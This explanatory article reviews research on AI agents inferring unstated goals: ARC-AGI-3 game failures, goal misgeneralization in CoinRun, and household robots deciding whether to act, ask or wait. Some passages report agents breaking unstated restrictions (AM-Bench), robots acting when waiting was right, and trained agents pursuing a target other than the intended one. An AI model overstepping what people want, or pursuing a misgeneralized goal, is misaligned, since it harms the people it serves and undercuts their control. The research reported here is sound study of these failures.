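ARC Prize wrote down a correct strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare it with the models' written reasoning. People then checked the findings. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the default tests, so ARC Prize analyzed it using separate runs that prompted it to describe its thinking. ARC Prize names the most common failure but gives no counts, so the analysis is better evidence that these failures occur than of how often they do.

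### Correct observations that lead nowhere

In *cd82*, the player must turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern in the top left corner. By step 4, Opus 4.7 knew which key turned the container, and by step 6 it had seen another key apply paint. It never combined the two to copy the pattern, and it scored 0%. In *cn04*, it learned at step 23 that it could rotate a shape and then place it, which was the right way to play. But it thought the goal was to make whole shapes overlap, and by step 60 it was treating changes in the top row as progress.

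ARC Prize found this pattern more often than any other. The model's observations were correct but covered only what each key did. To find the target, it also had to work out the purpose of those effects, such as why a game would let the player turn a container before dipping it.

Opus 4.7 tended to adopt one explanation early and act on it with confidence, while GPT-5.5 considered more explanations, including correct ones, but often failed to commit to any. In *ka59*, GPT-5.5 correctly identified two target outlines and a second character it could switch to, but never used them in a plan. In Bayesian terms, Opus gave one explanation more probability than the evidence supported, while GPT-5.5 kept its probability spread over many explanations after the evidence had begun to favour one.

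### Mistaking a new game for a familiar one

Both models also explained unfamiliar games by comparing them to known ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. In *ls20*, the player has to make a key match a goal. GPT-5.5 treated it as Breakout, in which the player destroys bricks with a ball, and scored 0%. It took *cd82* for a game about sand, or for Flood-It, a puzzle in which the player fills a board with one colour.

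When a new game looks like a familiar one, the model can adopt the familiar game's target along with its rules. It then uses its actions to test details of the wrong game. A few contrary results can overturn such a belief, as the earlier calculation with a confident false prior showed, but only if the model runs tests that could produce them.

### Winning under a false theory

Opus 4.7 completed the first level of *ka59* in 37 actions while working from the wrong theory that a click teleported its active character. The level was easy enough to win anyway. The second level required the player to match shapes and push objects. Opus kept its theory, inferred that it had to click each target to fill it, and never recovered.

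A win is equally strong evidence for a true theory and for a false one that predicted it just as confidently. ARC Prize therefore recommends explicitly checking why the model won a level before it applies its theory to the next.

Starting from a correct theory did not always help. In *ar25*, Opus understood on the first level that objects moved as mirror images. On the second level, it discovered at step 227 that it could move the mirror's axis, but then invented rules about punching holes and needing a flip.

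Both scores behind this analysis were below 1%, and later models have overtaken them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, with ARC Prize's Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%. The official harness may also have caused some of the early failures. When OpenAI used a harness that retained GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Smaller models still make many of the same mistakes, and a November 2026 study examined them much more closely.

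### People and a model in the same game

Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, studied a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that runs on a single graphics card. The model sees images of the board and writes Python code to inspect the game's record and play actions. In one game, *ls20*, the player can enter the goal only when the key has the right shape, colour and orientation. Stepping on certain floor tiles changes the key.

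The researchers replayed, on the game's own engine, four games by the model and seven by people to see exactly which tile each player touched. Six of the seven people completed all seven levels. The model stopped on level 4 once, level 5 twice and level 6 once.

Level 1 requires turning the key once. Five of the six people who finished the game did so, and the other turned it four times. The model's counts were one, five, five and nine. In two of its games, it kept turning the key because it treated a match between key and goal, which is necessary but not sufficient for winning, as the completion of the level.

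On level 3, the model noticed the new colour tile in all four games and once called it a "color wheel". In three of those games, it still took a key of the wrong colour to the goal and lost a life. All seven people used the colour tile before they turned the key.

Aioanei and colleagues also looked at what players do after an unexplained event. In one session, a person stepped on the turning tile, saw the key match the goal, and paused for 3.6 seconds. Two actions later, they stepped on the tile again, which undid the match but let them see a second time what the tile did. In a similar position, the model noticed a flash but concluded that it had collected the tile, and headed for the goal. The goal would open whether the model had collected the tile or the tile had turned the key, so reaching it could not show which explanation was right. The model corrected itself nine calls later.

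The researchers call the habit of returning to an unexplained event *momentum*. Of 18 recordings of people completing the game, 17 show a longer pause than usual after the key's first turn, and nine show the player turning it again before entering the goal. The model turned the key again in one of four games, but four games are too few to compare the rates. Players may have other reasons for going back, so the recordings don't establish that they did so because they wanted to understand.

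### Where failed attempts went wrong

To find out why the model got stuck, Aioanei and colleagues selected 109 attempts that had ended on an uncompleted level. The same system had completed nearly all of these levels in other attempts. Stronger language models read each attempt alongside the game's source code and assigned the failure a main cause.

| Main cause | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Wrong theory of the level | 38 |
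| The model had a plan, but the run ended | 20 |
| Misread the board or its own printed output | 13 |
| Found the right idea and abandoned it | 13 |
| Inexact measurement in its code | 9 |
| Acted on a rule without checking it | 8 |
| Fault in the harness, usually the loss of a learned rule | 8 |

These categories are rough. The researchers had 32 of the attempts read again without the earlier labels, and the two readings agreed on the main cause in only 16. They disagreed about as often on whether the model had tested its rule before relying on it. According to the first reading, the model ran a proper test in eight of the 32 attempts; according to the second, it did so in 21.

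In one attempt at *cn04*, the model pressed one key, saw one piece move, and concluded that it controlled only that piece. It never tried clicking another piece, though all six successful attempts at that level included such a click within nine actions. In another attempt at the same game, the model had the right target and used a program to search for an arrangement that would satisfy it. The program left out one piece's offset and found no solution, so the model rejected the target. With the offset included, the search finds four solutions.

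The second case shows how an error about the rules can become an error about the target. The model also took completing level 3 of *cd82* as proof that its table of paint-pouring rules was correct, although its winning plan had never used the rule for pouring left.

### Facts, advice and unaided recovery

The model made many of its serious mistakes when it already had the evidence it needed. The researchers examined eight levels on which one attempt had been far less efficient than another. In six of them, the model had found a useful rule during the less efficient attempt and then misread or miscalculated something in its own output.

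They went back to the point of the mistake in several games and sampled new replies under three conditions. The model received its original request, the same request with five sentences of advice to check its work, or the original request with a computed note containing the missed fact. The table shows how often the model's next step matched the one in a successful attempt, based on 16 to 48 replies per entry.

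| Mistake | Original request | Advice to check | Computed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ar25*: effect of a control | 88% | 75% | 100% |
| *r11l*: a click places the piece | 47% | 19% | 94% |
| *ft09*, level 1: a pattern misread as matching | 15% | 6% | 69% |
| *ft09*, level 2: one cell copied wrongly | 6% | 0% | 50% |
| *tu93*: a move in the successful attempt | 9% | 13% | 25% |

The model could use a fact it was given, but advice to check did not lead it to find the fact itself. (The measure counts only agreement with one successful attempt, so it misses other good moves.) Better next moves did not lead to better scores, however. The researchers played all 25 public games 39 times with a package of such notes and other aids, and 39 times without it. The average score was 19.2 with the package and 18.8 without it, a difference well within the margin of error.

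Adding information can make an agent perform worse. When the harness supplied a computed summary of the game at every turn, the model completed 41 to 43 levels in runs of ten games, compared with 45 without the summary. Late in a game, the summaries took up more than half of each message and left less room for the model's own history.

Aioanei and colleagues tested each fix by restoring the board and the conversation at a chosen point in a failed attempt. They then let the model continue ten times with the fix and ten times without it, with the same token limit. Across four such points, the model completed the level in 19 of 40 continuations without a fix, even though the original attempts had each failed after using at least 82,000 tokens on the level.

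A model's replies vary from one sample to the next, so a failed attempt may just be unlucky. If someone applied a useless fix once at each of these four points, the model would still have a probability of about 0.92 of completing at least one of the levels, given the observed recovery rates, and the fix would seem to have worked. Only a comparison with continuations that don't get the fix can separate its effect from that of a second chance.

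One fix passed this test in the game the researchers designed it for. In *vc33*, a bar turned orange partway through a series of clicks and then back to grey, but the images sent to the model left out the orange stage. At one point in that game, a message about the missing colour raised completions from 9 of 20 to 17 of 20. Had the researchers compared those 17 only with the original failure, they would have credited the message with all of them. At three points in other games, the model completed 14 of 30 continuations both with and without the message, even though it mentioned the colour in nearly every continuation that included the message.

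### More checking, fewer levels

Because the model rarely checked its rules, the researchers tried training it to check them. They collected replies from other games, had them rewritten to include checks, and trained the model on 736 of the rewritten replies. The original and the trained model then each played the same 30 new games once, with 48 minutes per game.

| | Original model | Trained model |
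|---|---|---|
| Replies that defined a rule | 68 | 678 |
| Share of those rules checked against the record | 18% | 82% |
| Median length of a reply, in tokens | 378 | 1,370 |
| Median replies per game | 39 | 94 |
| Levels completed | 141 | 55 |
| Games won | 22 | 7 |

Checking used time and tokens, but the experiment does not prove that it caused the decline, because the training also changed the length of the replies and how often the model defined rules. The model mostly learned to check its rules against what had already happened. After a surprise, it still rarely compared its expectation with what it saw and tried to tell explanations apart, doing so in 5% of cases before training and 7% after.

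Every training example contained a check, so the model had no examples of when to skip one. A check is worth making only if its result could change what the agent does next, just as choosing a blue sphere was more informative than choosing another blue cube. Testing rules against old results cannot help an agent choose between two theories that both fit all of those results.

### How people recover from wrong ideas

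In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) told people that the goal of each public ARC-AGI-3 game was unknown and asked them to say everything they thought aloud as they played. The dataset contains 144 games completed by 64 people and 250 played by language models, 150 of them with harnesses such as VISTA and Schema.

The researchers listed 354 mechanisms in the games, such as a support that disappears after a click. They added code to detect when each mechanism first took effect, and used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge when players first understood it, based on their words and actions. The researchers checked 100 of these judgements by hand and found that 97 were correct.

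People understood 4.0% of the mechanisms before seeing them take effect, compared with 5.6% to 13.2% for the models. In *tu93*, for example, one person identified a green endpoint as the goal at least nine actions before reaching it. Early recognition can come from the opening screen or from earlier levels, so it does not show that a model remembered the game from training.

People also compared the game they were playing to a familiar one about as often as models did. They did so in 26% of their games, and models with the VISTA, Schema and OPINE-World harnesses did so in 22% of their successful games. One person took an object in *bp35* for a teleport pipe from the Mario games, tried to use it, and dropped the idea when it didn't work. A model compared *lf52* to peg solitaire and went on to win. These cases suggest that the problem in ARC Prize's replays was less the use of analogies than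 the failure to drop the ones that didn't fit.

The two groups differed most clearly in how they explored. Liu and colleagues classified the actions that players took at least partly to gain information.

| Reason for seeking information | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring something unfamiliar, with no hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Testing a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Investigating an unexpected result | 9.8% | 4.8% |
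| A combination of these | 0.1% | 35.5% |

Exploring without a hypothesis can reveal possibilities an agent had not considered. One person in *lf52* said they did not know what some new purple objects were, clicked on them, and then tried jumping another object over them. The gap between people and models in this kind of exploration may be smaller than it looks, since some of the models' combined actions could include it.

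Models were also more likely than people to name a possible target before they had worked out the goal of a level. They had at least one candidate on 79 of 83 such occasions, compared with 36 of 57 for people. A candidate gives the agent something to test, but it can also lead the agent to stop searching too early.

Both groups corrected most of the false beliefs that the researchers identified (11 of 15 for people and 451 of 593 for the models). The models were not necessarily wrong 40 times as often, because their errors are easier to identify. They write their rules down in notes and code, while people often describe a mechanism loosely. For example, a person might say that an enemy "follows" them without saying how far behind, which leaves little that could be false. Such loose descriptions appeared in half of the people's games and 14% of the models' successful ones.

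Players also don't state everything they understand. The researchers found evidence that people understood 78% of the necessary mechanisms on the levels they reached, even though all of these people completed their games. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 78% with the Standard harness, where it won 12 of the 25 games, and 41% with the Provider Adapter, where it won all 25. The Provider Adapter keeps most of the model's reasoning private, so the lower figure reflects what was recorded rather than what the model understood.

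With that caution, the records suggest that models can lose a correct idea. Under the Standard harness, Astra later abandoned or distorted 55 of the 221 mechanisms it had recognised, compared with 4 of 132 under the Provider Adapter.

The choice of games also limits the comparison. Liu and colleagues kept only completed games by people, and they calculated the models' correction rate from successful games. For example, if 100 people adopt a false target, 60 correct it and win, and 40 keep it until they give up, a dataset of winners would show a correction rate of 100% instead of 60%. The real correction rates are therefore probably lower than the recorded ones, and the dataset offers little evidence about why people fail. Players can still win without any recorded correction of a false belief, as happened with four of the people's errors and 142 of the models'.

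### An older version of the problem: CoinRun

Before language models played such games, researchers had seen agents learn the wrong target during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with many levels. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so the agent got the same reward whether its goal was to get the coin or to go to the end.

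When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, which means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different target from the one its rewards were meant to teach. It happens because of the identifiability problem described earlier and because the network tends to learn whichever of two targets is simpler or more often useful.

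"Go to the end" was ambiguous, because the agent might have learned either to reach the final wall or to keep moving right. To test this, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest value to positions just before the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different targets from the same rewards, and neither target was the coin.

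Success rates can hide this failure. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The small difference could come from better skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so the standard agent's success rate doesn't show that it was pursuing the coin. The comparison has the same purpose as the unaided continuations in the study by Aioanei and colleagues.

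A language model playing an unfamiliar game can revise its target using the results it sees during play, whereas the CoinRun agent had finished learning before the coin moved. For agents like this, the fix has to be made in the training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

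A small share of such levels is not always enough. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, a mouse had to find cheese in the upper right corner. When they let the cheese appear in a wider area around the corner, the agent kept using the location as a guide until the area was quite large. In another maze, an agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which required a key, and there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it did not need. Keys had been scarce in training, so collecting them had almost always helped.

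In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why an agent can learn the wrong target when few training levels distinguish it from the true one. Suppose the total reward for a level lies between 0 and 1, and the two targets differ in a share α of the training levels. An agent that always pursues the false target loses no reward on the other levels, so its average loss is at most α. If the targets differ in 1% of levels, the average loss is at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average reward can produce an agent that pursues the false target.

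Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that in two of their own maze environments, ordinary training produced the wrong target until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right one. In a third, the threshold was about 1%. They then chose training levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent actually gets. An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the method selects those levels more often. When the cheese was in the corner in 99% of levels, every version of the method led the agent to the right target, while ordinary training did not.

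The method depends on a good estimate of the best possible reward. In the keys-and-chests maze, one version used the highest reward the agent had achieved so far as its estimate. The agent seldom did well by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low and the method failed to select the levels it should have. That version did worse than ordinary training. The method also assumes that rewards on the rare levels correctly reflect the true target, and that training can include such levels.

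## What can a household robot infer when nobody tells it what to do?

A household robot that guesses what a person wants may never find out whether it was right. ARC-AGI-3 shows a new level after a win, and CoinRun gave a reward for collecting the coin, but a kitchen provides no such signal. If nobody has said what the person wants, the robot has to infer it from the state of the room, what the person does, and what they did on earlier days. It also has to allow for the possibility that the person may want no help, which no game includes.

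### What a room reveals

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) argues that a room people live in reflects their efforts to make it the way they want. A robot can therefore learn something about their wishes from a single look. Suppose an unbroken vase stands in the middle of a hallway. If the people who live there didn't care about it, one of them would probably have knocked it over by now. The intact vase is evidence that they have been walking around it, and that the robot should too.

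The robot did not see what happened before it arrived, so the method considers every past that could have led to the present state s. If θ stands for what the person cares about, then

p(s | θ) = Σ p(past | θ),

where the sum runs over all pasts that end in s. Suppose a careless person breaks the vase on one crossing in ten and a careful person never does. After 20 crossings, the vase would still be whole with probability 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 if the person were careless, and with certainty if the person were careful. If the robot began with even odds, it should now be 89% sure that the person cares about the vase. After a single crossing it should be only 53% sure.

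The inference therefore depends on how long people have been in the home. Shah and colleagues' algorithm assumes the robot knows this length of time and the effects of every action. In small simulated worlds, it inferred both what a robot should avoid disturbing and how people wanted things arranged.

A robot can learn more from a room about what to leave alone than about what to do next. It can infer some of the unstated restrictions that the agents in AM-Bench broke in every completed run. But the room mostly reflects wishes that people have already acted on. If there is a pile of dirty plates, the robot may not be able to tell whether to wash them, because people may not mind the pile or may not have had time to wash up.

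### Comparing a person's actions with predictions

When the state of the room fits several possible tasks, watching the person can help the robot work out which one is intended. A person's actions, unlike the robot's own, are evidence about the target because the person knows what they want.

Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, tested this with a building game. A person and a robot arm take turns placing nine coloured pieces in a grid of 4 by 4 by 4 cells. Each has a picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and neither sees the other's picture. The robot therefore knows half of its target and has to infer the rest. It starts with four candidate pictures, each with a probability of 0.25, and updates its belief in three steps:

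1. For each candidate, a language model predicts what the person would plausibly do if that were their picture.
2. The model compares each set of predictions with what the person has actually done and rates how well they agree.
3. The robot treats the ratings as likelihoods and updates its belief by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the person places the red piece on the left, and the ratings for the four candidates are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Because the candidates started out equally probable, these are also their new probabilities. If the next move gets ratings of 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the probabilities become 0.70, 0.23, 0.05 and 0.02. The second move fitted the first two candidates equally well, so the first is still three times as probable as the second. An exact calculation would need a full model of how a person plays under each candidate, and the language model's ratings are an easier substitute.

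Five graduate students played with this system, with the same system without the inference about their picture, and with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Games averaged 5.2, 6.4 and 10.2 steps respectively. With five people, the difference between the first two is only suggestive. Everyone finished with the two language-model systems, but four of the five gave up on the trained policy in frustration, so its average includes one finished game and four abandoned ones. The probability the system assigned to the correct picture rose on average at both updates. The students could also talk to the robot, so some of the evidence came from speech.

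The trained policy failed because it had learned to cooperate with a partner that behaved as it did, and people behave differently. In simulation, two copies of the policy succeeded together in all ten games, taking five steps on average. Any inference from behaviour can fail in the same way, because its likelihoods are only as good as the robot's model of how people act.

### Reading a change on the table

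A change in the scene can also suggest the next step. *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that monitors a table with a depth camera. When something has moved and the scene is still again, a vision-language model receives one image from before the change and one from after it. The model has a general instruction to work out the person's next move and make it for them if it is unambiguous. Otherwise, it is instructed to wait.

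The researchers ran 120 trials of three tasks. In 60, the person added a block to an unfinished sum and the robot had to complete it. In 30, the person sorted three fruits and vegetables onto two mats and the robot had to place the fourth. In the other 30, the person put down a peeler and the robot had to move the potato to the cutting board. Two comparison versions also received a request, which either stated the rule for the task or gave a broad aim such as completing the equation together.

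| | No request | Request with the rule | Request with a broad aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot did the right thing unaided | 87.5% | 79.2% | 82.5% |
| Robot asked a useful question, then did it | 7.5% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| Failure | 5.0% | 4.2% | 9.2% |
| Robot waited when no action was right (60 extra trials) | 76.7% | 50.0% | 60.0% |

In the main trials, the differences in failure rate are small enough to be chance. A request added little because each scene had one correct next move that anyone could work out. The last row covers scenes in which no block completed the sum, or in which the person put down a scoop that was no use for any of the food. In those scenes, the robot did better without a request. The difference was clear against the version that had the rule (p = 0.005) and less certain against the other (p = 0.053). A request implies that there is something to do, which may have made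 the model more likely to act. Even without a request, the robot picked something up in almost a quarter of the trials in which it should have waited.

A rule in the harness may have contributed to these errors. When the model's reasoning settles on the same object three times in a row, the harness stops the reasoning, fixes that object as the one to move and removes the option to wait. But in the main trials, the rule raised the share of appropriate responses from 75.8% to 95.0%. Timing had a larger effect. When the harness called the model every one or two seconds instead of after a completed change, fewer than a third of its responses were appropriate, often because the person was still in the middle of a movement.

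### Learning one person's routine

What a person wants can depend on habits that a robot can't infer from a single scene. Someone who takes out a mug might want coffee or hot water for tea. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* addresses this with a written memory of one person's routine, organised much like a reward machine. The memory lists the stages of the routine (such as preparing a meal and eating), the events that lead from one stage to the next, and the help the person may need at each stage. If the robot sees an empty bowl on the desk, it should bring the cereal in the first stage but put the bowl away in a later one.

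Once a second, a vision-language model reads this memory and recent camera frames, then chooses a task or chooses to do nothing. A separate model trained for robot control carries out the task. At the end of each day, the vision-language model reviews the day's video, including anything the person did without help, and revises the memory.

The researchers recorded one person having breakfast at a desk on five days and labelled 1,146 moments with the most natural way to help. At 673 of them, the right choice was to do nothing. The table gives F1 scores for the fifth day. F1 combines *precision*, the share of the system's proposals that were right, with *recall*, the share of the moments calling for a task at which the system proposed it. A perfect score is 1. The last column shows how often the full system succeeded with the real arm.

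| Task | No memory | Memory as a list of rules | Memory organised by stage | Successes with the arm, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the cereal | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 9 |
| Bring the milk | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Put the cereal away | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 8 |
| Put the milk away | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 5 |
| Put the bowl away | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 8 |
| Throw away the used wipe | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 8 |
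| Do nothing | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.77 | – |

Without a memory, the model was nearly as good at bringing the cereal and throwing away the wipe, because it could infer those tasks from seeing an empty bowl or a used wipe. It almost never brought the milk, because seeing someone pour cereal is not enough to tell that this person wants milk next. The robot arm succeeded in 41 of 60 attempts, compared with 23 for the best version in which a single model both chose and carried out the tasks.

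The researchers also tested an earlier event-driven system from Liu and colleagues' group, which offered almost no help at breakfast. Anyone could work out the answers to the tabletop tasks, while the desk tasks depended on this person's habits. On the fifth day that system still chose correctly at about 60% of the moments. Doing nothing was right at 118 of the 197, so even a robot that never helps can look fairly accurate.

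Memory made the robot offer help sooner and more often. The delay before it proposed the right task fell from about five seconds on the first day to one second on the fifth. But it also proposed a task at about 25% of the moments when it should have done nothing, compared with 15% for the model without a memory. Some of these errors occurred when the person briefly handled an object but did not use it.

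A remembered routine is a prior that can be wrong. When the person switched to a different routine, with vitamins instead of cereal, the robot did worse on the first day with its old memory than with no memory. After one evening of revision, the memory worked as well as one built from scratch for the new routine, while an unrevised copy remained worse than no memory. These results suggest that the memory can adapt, but they come from one person who repeated the same sequence of actions every day.

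A robot can also learn a routine by counting past events. In *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning*, Gonzalez, Shovo and Ayub (2026) predict a person's next activity, and then the next object the person will use, from how often each followed the same recent sequence. If the sequence is new, the system looks for a shorter one that has occurred before. When the most likely object has a probability below 0.5, GPT-4.1 chooses between the leading candidates.

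The data came from simulated households, with 65 days for training and 10 for testing. The full system had an average F1 of 0.73 over activities and objects. Counting alone scored 0.72, the language model alone 0.29, and SLaTe-PRO, a much larger neural model, 0.74. The language model therefore added almost nothing to the counts on ordinary days. When other people, pets or toddlers also moved objects, the full system beat SLaTe-PRO by 0.05 to 0.20. The researchers did not report how counting alone did on those days, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from the language model.

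These scores measure only predictions, and predicting that someone will use an object does not establish that they want a robot to fetch it. The only robot test was a demonstration in which the robot brought coffee to someone who usually drank it at the computer at 6 a.m. The researchers supplied the label for the person's activity.

### When the robot must infer the preference itself

Preference-based Planning, a set of tests in *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), measures how much worse a model performs when it has to infer a person's preference instead of reading it. The tests do give the model an instruction, but a vague one such as "Prepare an apple", which doesn't specify whether to wash or cut the apple or where to put it. The model also gets three recordings of the person's earlier actions in other rooms, with no explanation.

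The tests cover 290 preferences, of which 75 concern details of an action (such as how full to fill a glass), 135 concern choices (such as where food belongs), and 80 concern the order of steps. The main experiments use the last two kinds. Error is the number of actions one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's plan into the correct one. Correct plans averaged about 16 actions for choices and 36 for order.

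| How the model gets the preference | Choices, GPT-5.5 | Choices, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Order, GPT-5.5 | Order, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans straight from the recordings | 6.07 | 8.72 | 21.92 | 24.51 |
| States the preference, then plans | 2.41 | 4.28 | 12.48 | 12.57 |
| Receives the correct preference | 0.14 | 0.16 | 9.77 | 10.24 |

For preferences about choices, GPT-5.5 and Gemini both planned nearly perfectly once they had the correct preference, so almost all the difficulty was in inferring it. For preferences about order, both still made about ten errors per plan when given the correct preference, so long plans were hard even without the inference. Stating the preference in words before planning cut the errors by roughly half or more. GPT-5.5 received exact text records of the actions and Gemini received video, so the gap between them partly reflects the difficulty of seeing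 what happened.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often the models named the right preference with and without the recordings. For choices, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell only from 92% to 82% without them, because common sense already suggests where most things belong. For order, it fell from 78% to 19%. A model can therefore often guess where a person keeps the milk, but it usually needs the recordings to tell whether they wipe the counter before or after unpacking the shopping. Gemini named 68% of the order preferences correctly when the test took place in the room from the recordings, and 52% when the room was new.

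### Tests with hidden goals and with shortened instructions

*MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the model no task instruction. Its tests include 200 simulated household scenes with a hidden goal, and the model is told only that it is a household robot that should help. For example, when someone puts a carrot on a cutting board and starts searching the kitchen, the robot should infer that they need a knife. In 87 of the 200 scenes, however, the clues come from conversation. In one example in the prompt, a character says that it would be nice to drink some water, which is close to a request.

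The published scores combine these scenes with 390 others, in which a person is wrong about where something is. On average, GPT-4o's plans contained 2.9% of the actions in the reference answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's contained 2.5%, and people's contained 26%. People's low score suggests that the measure rejects many sensible ways to help, and so exaggerates the models' failure. Newer models have since replaced both. The models' errors are more informative than their scores. In a kitchen, models tended to predict that the person wanted to clean, even when the person was searching for something that somebody else had moved. They were inferring the goal from the type of room instead of from the person's actions.

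*VagueBench* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), in contrast, always supplies an instruction. It contains 1,303 pairs of instructions, one detailed and one shortened, such as "heat up the bread with the microwave" and "heat the bread". Three reviewers had to agree that both versions had the same aim and that the short one was clear in its setting. The shorter versions lowered the success rates of six agents by 5 to 15 percentage points, 8 on average. Most of the agents also returned an empty plan more often.

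A real robot arm succeeded in five of ten attempts when told to "put the two earphones from red and blue cubes on the table", but in only one of ten when told to "put the earphones on the table". With so few attempts, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The shorter instruction omits how many earphones there are and where to find them, so the robot had more to work out. VagueBench shows that agents rely on details that people consider unnecessary, but it does not test what agents do when they are given no instruction.

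### Acting, asking or waiting

Even a robot that infers wishes well has to decide when its best guess is good enough. Suppose correct help is worth 1, a mistake costs 3, a question costs 0.2, and waiting is worth 0. If p is the probability that the robot's best guess is right, then acting is worth

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3.

Acting is worth 4p − 3, which is above zero only when p is above 0.75, so below that level the robot should wait rather than act. If the person certainly wants something and one question will reveal what it is, asking is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Acting is then better than asking only when 4p − 3 is above 0.8, which means p must be above 0.95.

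On these assumptions, asking is always better than waiting, but that is no longer true when the person may not want help. Let w be the probability that they want help. Asking leads to useful help with probability w, and the question subtracts 0.2 from the value whether or not they want help, so the expected value of asking is w − 0.2.

| Probability that the best guess is right (p) | Probability that the person wants help (w) | Value of acting | Value of asking | Best choice |
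|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.80 | Act |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Ask |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | −1.00 | 0.40 | Ask |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | −2.60 | −0.05 | Wait |

If the robot is unlikely to act correctly, it should wait when the chance that the person wants help is below 20%. This threshold matters for a robot that makes a new decision every second. On the last day of the desk study, a robot that asked a question at 5% of the 197 moments would have interrupted breakfast ten times in under four minutes.

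The thresholds also depend on how bad a mistake would be. If bringing the wrong item carries a penalty of 0.5, acting is better than waiting when the robot is more than 33% sure of its guess, and better than asking when it is more than 87% sure. If the robot might throw away an important document, with a penalty of 20, these thresholds rise to about 95% and 99%. The robot should therefore offer milk on much weaker evidence than it would need to empty a desk.

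These rules work only if the robot's confidence matches how often it is right. In the desk study, the system with the staged memory had a precision on the fifth day of 0.93 for bringing the cereal and 0.84 for bringing the milk, but between 0.34 and 0.71 for the four clearing-up tasks. With a penalty of 3 per mistake, only the two deliveries would be worth making without asking, and asking first would be better even for those. Proposing the right task a few seconds early counts as a mistake in these figures, though in practice it would deserve a penalty of less than 3. The system cannot ask questions, and its designers acknowledge that asking is often the right response when the situation is ambiguous.

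*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a task called Ask-to-Act to test whether an agent can learn to ask questions. The agent receives an instruction such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in a simulated home with several cups. It has to search the rooms and can ask yes-or-no questions about an object's appearance, size or location. Each question carries a penalty, so the choice of question matters. If four cups are equally likely, two questions that each rule out half of the remaining cups will identify the right one, for a total penalty of 0.4. Asking about one cup at a time takes 2.25 questions on average.

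The researchers trained the agent, a vision-language model, by reinforcement learning. Another language model, which knew the layout of the home and the right object, worked out the best sequences of questions, and the agent earned rewards for following them. The trained agent beat all the alternatives, including GPT-4o, in success rate by 40.3% in unfamiliar homes and by 19.1% on tasks that needed more questions than any in training. An agent that earned rewards only for completing parts of the task did little better than chance. Agents can learn to ask useful questions, but here they needed detailed feedback from a model that already knew the answer.

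Ask-to-Act covers only part of the decision a robot faces without an instruction. In its task, the person is certain to want a cup moved, so w is 1 and waiting is never the best choice. A robot watching someone eat breakfast also has to decide whether to interrupt.
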